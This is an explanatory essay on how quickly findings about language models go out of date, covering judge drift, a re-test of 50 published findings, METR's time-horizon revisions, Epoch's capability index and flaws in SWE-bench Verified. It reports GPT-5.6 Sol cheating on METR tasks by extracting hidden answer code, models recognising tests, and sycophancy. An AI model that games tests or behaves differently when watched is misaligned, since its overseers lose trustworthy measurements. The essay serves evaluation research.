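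Kaplan's argument does not apply if the judge changes between the two tests. In the earlier paper, Kaplan had Claude Opus 5 rate some replies that Claude Sonnet 5 had already rated on a seven-point scale. Opus 5 scored them 0.36 points lower on average. Kaplan had set 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest, so a tester who used Sonnet 5 for the baseline and Opus 5 for the later test could have found a meaningful drop in quality when nothing but the judge had changed. Both judges ranked the techniques under test in the same order.

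An update can change more than a judge model's average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judge models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma may have become slightly stricter, but the evidence was weak. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

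Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a set of human-labelled answers and having the current judge rescore them at intervals. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In 60 trial runs where the judge was switched from one Gemini version to another, Li's method identified the judge as the cause every time.

Zhang and Yang suggest a similar check of about 200 scores before a tester starts using a new judge. If all scores have shifted together, the tester can adjust the old ones. If the order of the answers has changed, the tester has to rescore the saved answers with the new judge. Testers should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

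### Test-like questions and other limits

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers have also studied this problem in the most capable models. Two judge models gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Among the 30 self-interest questions, though, the most test-like ones showed as much drift as the others.

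Kaplan also counted how often the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. The original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11 to 15% of prompts. The figure rose to 75% when Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, but the model's self-interest score did not change. These checks make it less likely that test recognition produced the results, but the evidence is weak. Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison, and if a model behaved better on all the test questions alike, the correlation would still be zero.

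The study is a preprint by a single author, Kaplan, who also wrote the questions and decided which answers count as aligned. In the main check of the judge, Kaplan labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60. Most doses had only one training run. Kaplan calculated the detection limits and the bounds on null results after the experiments. The code and scores are public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

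The finding about hidden drift comes from one 9-billion-parameter model, since Llama has no reasoning to switch off. Chua and colleagues (2025), whom Kaplan cites, trained the larger Qwen3-32B on wholly harmful medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. This agrees with Kaplan's result at the 100% dose, but they did not test intermediate doses or the same model with reasoning off. Kaplan did not test commercial models, ordinary updates by their providers, or a model that hides a change on purpose. The figure of 3 points therefore applies only to these questions and this model, and anyone using another frozen benchmark has to measure its detection limit separately.

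## Fifty published findings re-tested on newer models

Kaplan could calculate how large a change one test would miss because Kaplan had altered the models deliberately. Most of what people believe about language models rests on looser evidence. A paper reports that models invent references or miscount letters, and people cite it for years while companies replace the models it tested. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked how well such claims last by re-testing 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

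The findings first appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report on the study in *Nature*.

### How much of an effect remains

The original papers measured their effects in different units, so Queen and Zou convert each new result to a relative effect size:

$$e = \frac{\text{effect in the newer model}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

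A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as originally reported, 0 means it is gone, and a negative value means it has reversed. For each finding, the researchers fit a trend line to the values by release date and read its value for September 2026. If a fifth or less of the original effect remains, they call the finding expired. Otherwise they class it as weakened, persisting or strengthened.

Suppose a paper from January 2025 reported that models abandoned 50% of their correct answers when a user challenged them. Someone repeats the experiment on five newer models, with these invented results:

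| Model's release date | Correct answers abandoned | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 45% | 0.90 |
| March 2025 | 30% | 0.60 |
| September 2025 | 10% | 0.20 |
| March 2026 | 20% | 0.40 |
| September 2026 | 0% | 0.00 |

The best-fitting straight line starts at 0.82 and falls by 0.033 a month, reaching 0.02 in September 2026. The finding has therefore expired. The line fell below 0.20 around April 2026, so the finding lasted about 15 months from publication.

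Yet the model from March 2026 still abandons a fifth of its correct answers. Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. The verdict describes the trend across the panel, so anyone using a particular model needs that model's own result. The line also depends on which models are in the panel. If the last model had abandoned 25% of its answers instead of none, the line would end at 0.32 and the finding would no longer count as expired. With 20 models, each one has less influence, though the newest and oldest still affect the slope the most.

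### Which findings expired

By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired by September 2026. Another 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger.

Most of the expired findings describe things older models could not do. Newer models can usually count the letters in a word, do arithmetic in bases other than ten and find a fact in the middle of a long text. They also rarely abandon a correct answer because a user objects. A few expired findings describe other behaviour, such as leaking private details when summarising meetings and declining to answer more often in Arabic than in English. Older models also preferred AI-written abstracts to human ones, but that preference has reversed in the fitted trend.

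Some of the weakened findings may come from the way language models learn. One is the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to work out that "B is A". Others concern questions that require combining two facts, and instructions spread over several turns of a conversation. Social biases, judges' preference for longer answers and the invention of nonexistent software packages have also weakened without disappearing. The same is true of susceptibility to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model will read.

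The 11 findings that persisted or grew mostly concern preferences and judgement. Three grew: models favour their own writing when acting as judges, praise what the user already likes, and choose some numbers too often when asked for a random one. There is no obvious reason for the first two to fade as models become more capable. Developers also train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people may prefer agreeable ones, though the re-test does not establish a cause.

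Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fell in one experiment and rose in the other. Newer models give in less often when a user disputes a correct answer, but their praise follows the user's taste more closely than before. Calling them "less sycophantic" overall would therefore be inaccurate.

### Average lifetimes

According to UA.News, the expired findings lasted an average of about 16 months from publication. The shortest-lived finding, that models reason at needless length about simple sums, lasted about a month and a half. The finding that models disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

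The 16-month average probably understates how long findings last because it leaves out those that haven't expired. For example, a finding from September 2025 could enter the average only if it expired within a year. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate survival while some patients are still alive, and they use methods that also include the living patients' time.

Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, overstates the failures by saying that most claims fail "a few months after publication". Fewer than half of the 50 findings had expired. "Most" is right only if the weakened findings also count as failures, which brings the total to 39, and many of the weakened effects are still large enough to matter.

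### How far the 50 findings can be trusted

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings. Developers read the same papers and have good reason to fix well-known faults, so obscure ones that nobody has worked on may last longer. Although some faults would have faded anyway as models improved, the 44% is not a reliable estimate for published findings in general. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 58%.

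Differences between research areas are less certain still. Five of nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of eleven about sycophancy and deception, which is nearly the same rate. Three of ten findings about models as judges and raters persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40. If two of those ten had done so instead of three, the rates would have been equal.

Published effects may also have been too large. Striking results attract more citations, and they may be striking partly because of luck. The effect on self-interest that Kaplan found in the pilot shrank by about a third on new questions, with no newer model involved. This kind of shrinkage could account for some of the weakened findings, but it is a poor explanation for an effect that has almost disappeared.

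A larger difficulty is that the denominator of the relative effect comes from the original paper. The 20 models in the panel were all given the same test, so they can be compared directly. But the oldest dates from July 2024, so the panel leaves out GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, which much of the early research tested. Suppose a paper recorded an effect of 50 points and the trend now stands at 9. The relative effect is 0.18, and the finding has expired. If the original model would show an effect of only 30 points under today's scoring and settings, the relative effect is 0.30 and the finding has not expired. An error in the old figure can therefore change whether a finding counts as expired, but not whether the effect is falling across the panel.

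Queen and Zou carried out reproduction checks, but the most direct check, running the original model again, is often impossible. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how models describe the structure of prompts, ten of the fifteen models named were no longer available when the researchers queried them again on 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, but Google has published its weights, so anyone with a copy could still run it.

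Reusing the original prompts keeps the questions fixed, but the results can mislead in two ways. Scoring software written in 2023 may misread a 2026 model's replies, as happened when GPT-4 started putting formatting marks around its programs. A famous prompt and its correct answer may also be in a model's training data. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers submitted to a 2026 conference from their titles alone, while the older Opus 4.6 recognised one. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol recognised any, so the risk varies between developers. Asking a model to count letters in a less famous word than "strawberry" would show whether it can count or has only memorised the answer.

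The study has not been peer-reviewed. Queen and Zou published it as a web page on 2 November 2026. Turner argues that months of review would have made the results outdated, which is a fair point about the September 2026 verdicts. Reviewers could still have examined the choice of findings and the old effect sizes, which do not go out of date.

### Invented references in the newest models

The best-known expired finding is from 2023. Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were to works that did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some other models still do.

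Because the measure is relative, the label "expired" alone doesn't mean that users can stop checking references. One fifth of 55% is 11%, so a model that invented one reference in nine would fall in the expired zone, and a researcher with 30 references would have about three false ones. The newest models appear to do much better, and Turner describes their rate as at or near zero.

Another test gave much higher error rates for a model that came out during the same period. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference error rate of 38.6% without web search and 7% with it. Anthropic has since released several newer models. The questions also differ from those of Walters and Wilder, so we can't divide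 38.6 by 55 to get a relative effect. But the result suggests that the decline depends partly on search tools and on how hard the questions are, neither of which a frozen set of prompts measures.

Halluhard also checks whether a cited work supports the claim attached to it. For Opus 4.5, the rate of these errors fell from 83.9% without web search to 29.5% with it. Neither the 2023 test nor a reader who only confirms that each reference exists would detect them.

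### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have become more common in published papers since 2023, even though the newest models produce fewer of them. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, made this point about the Stanford results, according to UA.News. He attributed the increase to the wider use of language models, including older ones.

Topaz led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. It found about 4 such references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team considers language models the likely cause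 but does not rule out more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or changes in how databases index publications.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references from four collections of papers and also found a sharp rise in invented ones. Yin estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone, whereas Topaz's team flagged 4,046 over more than three years in a set of similar size. The audits covered different papers and defined "invented" differently, which must account for much of the gap, so the rise is better established than the total.

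Neither audit contradicts the Stanford result. Papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so those that appeared in February 2026 mostly date from 2025, before the newest models in Queen and Zou's panel existed. The number of invented references in print also depends on more than the error rate:

$$\text{invented references in print} = \text{references written with AI} \times \text{share invented} \times \text{share nobody catches}$$

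If the share of references that models invent falls from 55% to 5% while people use models for 20 times as many references, the number of invented references still nearly doubles. Use has become common. A survey cited in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) found that 81% of researchers were actively using language models.

A small amount of older software can also dominate the errors. Suppose 80% of AI-written references come from a model that invents 1% of them and 20% from one that invents 55%. The overall rate is

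$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 55\% = 11.8\%,$$

and the older model accounts for more than nine-tenths of the false references.

Some users change models faster than others. Vercel, which gives developers access to many models through one service, reported in November 2026 that a model's use among paying teams peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. Some older models remain popular even on Vercel. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that 20% of teams use Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% use its successor, Haiku 5.5. Many teams use several models, so these percentages are not shares of traffic. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, but hospitals or universities with approved software may take much longer. A result for the newest model therefore applies to a workplace only if people there use that model.

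### Studies that appear after their models are outdated

Research can also be behind the newest models on the day it is published. Turner cites an April 2026 PLOS One paper that reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so most of the delay came before review. The paper acknowledges the limitation, and Turner does not criticise its design. The problem is that its conclusion refers to "generative AI", a term that covers many models the researchers did not test.

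Other fields have the same problem. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study of ethical risks in AI therapy that used models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. In cognitive science, *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) had already asked whether conclusions about the models of the day would become obsolete within months, and cited slow reviewing as a reason for concern.

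Queen and Zou measure how long a finding holds up starting from its publication date. If a paper reports on a model that is already two years old, the effect may have faded in newer models before the paper comes out.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, a 2026 audit, compared the publication dates of 5,242 biomedical papers with the dates on which providers withdrew the models used. It sets apart papers whose model was withdrawn within two years of publication and treats models with published weights as never retiring. The audit therefore measures whether other researchers can repeat the work, which is separate from whether the result applies to newer models. The availability of the original model doesn't determine how well a finding describes its successors.

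*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, warns against discounting findings by a fixed amount for their age: "Age is not an effect size". A newer model may score about the same on a task that was already easy but far better on programming. The audit cites OpenAI's scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but adds that the two evaluations used different prompts and tools, so the gap of nearly 42 points can't be credited to the newer model alone. Findings about people and institutions, such as how doctors divide work with an assistant, may stay informative for longer, although the model is part of what the researchers tested.

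### What an old finding still supports

In Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave while running on GPT-3.5 did not exist. Unless the study contained an error, that remains true of GPT-3.5 at the time, however later models perform. The statement that chatbots invent half their references is a different claim because it leaves out the date and the model.

An old result is a hypothesis about a current model, and it is useful because anyone can reuse its prompts and scoring rule to test it. How likely it is to hold depends on the kind of finding. Queen and Zou's results give more reason to doubt an old report that models cannot do something than one that models favour their own writing, but 50 selected findings are too few to establish a general rule.

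Evidence from several models may help too. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, argues that tables ranking models are obsolete by the time people read them, while a behaviour shared by all the models tested may be generic and so more interesting. That is a sensible reason to test more than one model, but even a shared behaviour can disappear in newer models. For example, models from different companies used to miscount letters, and most newer ones do not.

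A university deciding whether students must check AI-written references could repeat the 2023 test on the models its students use, with questions from their own subjects. The old 55% and the Stanford result for newer models don't give it an estimate for its own students. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, so it would be reasonable to keep requiring the check until someone has run the test.

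## METR's time horizon: a test revised and then outgrown

Queen and Zou took their starting values from old papers because many of the original models were no longer available. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, could still run many of the older models when it revised its best-known test in January 2026, so it tested them on the new version too. Their results changed by as much as 57%, and within months the strongest models had outgrown the new version as well.

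### Measuring ability in human working time

The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the model completes with a given probability. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.

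A model then attempts each task several times. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *β* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 1. The formula gives it a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If *β* were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes. Among real models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

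A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an AI can work independently, an interpretation METR (2026) rejects in a note on the measure's limitations. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to the work, so a 2-hour task is one that would take a new employee 2 hours. Someone who already knew the software would need less time.

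The time a task takes humans is also only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original test. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have succeeded about half the time on every task near its horizon.

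### New tasks and new results for old models

For the revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the instructions or human times of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

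METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Original test | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to one called Inspect. It ran three models on the new tasks in both programs and found almost the same horizons, so most of the change in horizons comes from the tasks and from chance.

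The table shows why METR needed to re-run the old models. Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon on the original test and 1.5 times on version 1.1. If METR had compared GPT-5's old 138 minutes with Opus 4.5's new 320, the ratio would have been 2.3, larger than on either test. METR could not have fixed the old values with a single correction, because the new tasks lowered some results and raised others. On the original test, the later version of GPT-4 seemed to have a horizon more than 50% longer than the earlier one's, but on the new tasks the two are level.

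In version 1.1, the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR points out that the new figure lies within the old 95% interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks, and most of the tasks in version 1.1 were in the original. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised test measures a slightly different quantity. METR accepted this because it thought the new suite was better.

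METR had to keep the original results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the trend that starts in 2019, because those models could not use the new test's tools without major changes to the software. The time horizon in that trend still doubles every 196 days, but the two versions of the trend share their earliest points, which makes the match less informative. If the new tasks would have lowered those models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, a trend measured entirely on version 1.1 would be steeper.

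The new long tasks made recent results more precise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110 to 1,268 minutes before the revision to 170 to 729 minutes after it, though the upper bound is still about four times the lower.

### An error that favoured the newest models

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve a little too shallow. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

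The formula explains why strong models gained from the error. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks, and the test has few longer tasks to show where it starts to fail. The curve reaches 50% at 12 hours with a *β* of 1 and at 17 hours with a *β* of 0.8, although the model's results are the same. A weak model fails many tasks in the suite, so its results determine much more precisely where the curve crosses 50%.

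METR could correct every model's horizon without rerunning any of them, because it had kept the results of the individual attempts. Anyone who noted a horizon before 3 March 2026 should look it up again before comparing it with a later one. The same applies to the values in the table above, which METR published in January.

### Too few tasks that the best models fail

A test reaches its ceiling when it is so easy that its scores can't distinguish between better systems. In February 2026, weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR (2026) described that version as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted, and none takes more than 30 hours.

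METR needs tasks on both sides of the point at which a model succeeds half the time in order to locate it. If a model passed every task, a longer horizon would always fit the data better than a shorter one, and the formula would give no upper limit. Opus 4.6 came close enough to passing every task that its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether progress sped up or the test had stopped measuring it properly.

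Near the ceiling, even results on very easy tasks can move the horizon. When METR recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. When METR instead left out the 34 tasks whose details are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research.

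The lengths of the hardest tasks are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might take 5. The longest estimates in a noisy list are likely to be too high, and a rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. METR considers the correction very uncertain, and most of the alternatives it tried give results within the original interval.

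Opus 4.6 scored near the test's ceiling, but the result still shows that it is better at these tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its exact lead is unknown. The lower end of its interval is 5 hours, far above the upper end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 106 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a longer horizon of at least 16 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

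### Three horizons for one model

A month later, the scoring of cheating became as important as the shortage of hard tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

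| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A smaller example shows how the same attempts can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the four attempts are left out. On these tasks alone, its horizon would be below, above or exactly 16 hours, respectively.

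METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits a user who wants to know how often the model will deliver acceptable work, but it may understate capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

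METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. The second reason is a weak check on the trend itself, because it assumes that the new model followed the trend.

Reviewers also have to apply the same rule for cheating to every model and look equally hard for violations. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than 8 hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If reviewers looked less closely at older models, those models' recorded horizons could be too long. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions could change the horizon recorded for the same model.

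### Longer tasks and a trend that holds up better

METR published a larger set of results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

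Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer horizons, but open-ended tasks also change the ability being measured. The same model could have a shorter horizon on the new suite than on version 1.1. Horizons from the two suites therefore belong on one trend line only if some models have been tested on both.

Two outside analyses suggest which conclusions are most likely to survive such revisions. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

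Doubling times are steadier because they depend on ratios. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between any two models' horizons is still correct, just as a new base period leaves a warming trend unchanged. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Checking this requires data that METR has not published.

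Even an accurate doubling time could misrepresent how much the models' ability has grown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models, while outside that range difficulty rose nearly as METR assumed. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

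GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch in 2023, at 3.5 minutes, so part of the rapid growth that followed probably reflects the scale. The flat stretch can't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, at 60 minutes, and about a year later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Even 5 hours, the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, would be a fivefold increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

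### Linking benchmarks that each last a short time

METR extends one test by adding harder tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, instead accepts that most benchmarks will soon become too easy and combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that took several benchmarks connect the old ones to the new ones, much as common questions connect two versions of a school test. The index rests on another logistic curve:

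$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the ability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, meaning the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch estimates all three together from the whole table of scores.

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one each have a slope of 1. The old benchmark's difficulty defines the zero of the scale.

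| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. Model B scores 88%, which corresponds to an ability 2 units above the difficulty, so its ability is 2. B scores only 27% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new difficulty is 3. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. A and C have never taken the same test, but we can place them on one scale because B took both.

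The example also shows why Epoch needs new benchmarks. Models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on the old benchmark, a difference easily lost in noise, but 73% and 88% on the new one.

The result depends heavily on the slope. If the new benchmark had a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, the same scores would put its difficulty at 4 and model C's ability at 6. The slope can't be determined from one model's scores on the two benchmarks, so linking them requires scores on both from several models of different abilities.

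A model's score on the index can change even when nobody retests the model. Suppose model D now takes both benchmarks and scores 95% on the old one and 73% on the new one. Its results imply that the new benchmark is about 2 units harder than the old one, whereas B's implied 3. If we give the two models equal weight, the estimated difference becomes 2.5. Model C drops from 4 to 3.5, and B drops from 2 to 1.75 because its score on the new benchmark now suggests a lower ability. Both new estimates are better, but someone who compares C's new value with one copied from last year's index would wrongly conclude that C had declined. Comparing values from the same edition avoids this mistake.

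Unlike METR's method, linking old scores in this way does not require a working copy of every old model, but any mistake in an old score remains in the calculation. Errors in one link also carry over into the next, as they do in a chained price index, so the distance between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 is less certain than the distance between two recent models.

In a report on Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR used an index of this kind, the company's own version of the ECI, to measure how fast the company was progressing. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made roughly two years of historical progress in one year. Because this compares progress at two different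 levels of the scale, it assumes that a point gained at the top represents as much improvement as a point gained lower down. A badly estimated slope on the newest benchmarks could stretch the top of the scale and look like faster progress.

### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that each model has a single ability that accounts for its scores on every benchmark. This is a reasonable approximation because stronger models tend to score higher on many tests at once, but it can fail badly when the models that connect the benchmarks are unusual.

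Suppose the old benchmark in the first example tests general knowledge, the new one tests programming, and model B is a programming specialist. B still scores 88% on the old test but now scores 73% on the new one instead of 27%. The new benchmark's calculated difficulty would fall from 3 to 1, and model C's calculated ability from 4 to 2. C would lose half its lead over A because of how a different company trained B. More connecting models would reduce this error if their strengths varied, but not if they all specialised in programming.

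METR's November results suggest that the assumption may hold less well for current models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, is easiest to apply to coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If models improve quickly at the first kind of work and slowly at the second, their index scores will depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. Since tests with automatic scoring are much cheaper to run, an index could easily contain too many of them and overstate progress on work that requires judgement.

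## Question sets with wrong answers, leaked questions or changed test software

Automatic scoring gives wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard measure of how well models write software. It had found that the benchmark rejected many correct programs and that some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

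### What SWE-bench Verified tests

Each of the 500 problems starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 public Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before a programmer resolved it, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second checks that the rest of the project still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

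The original programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so they can fail a different solution that works just as well. To remove problems with such tests, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original 2023 SWE-bench, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set when the set came out in August 2024, about double its earlier score. The model was the same, but OpenAI had removed bad problems and helped to replace the test software.

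The best score had reached 74.9% by August 2025 but rose to only 80.9% over the next six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown.

### The audit of 138 problems

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details missing from the issue. The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One of these came from a fix for three separate bugs, but the model receives a description of only one and fails unless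 it also fixes the other two. The remaining 7 problems had other faults.

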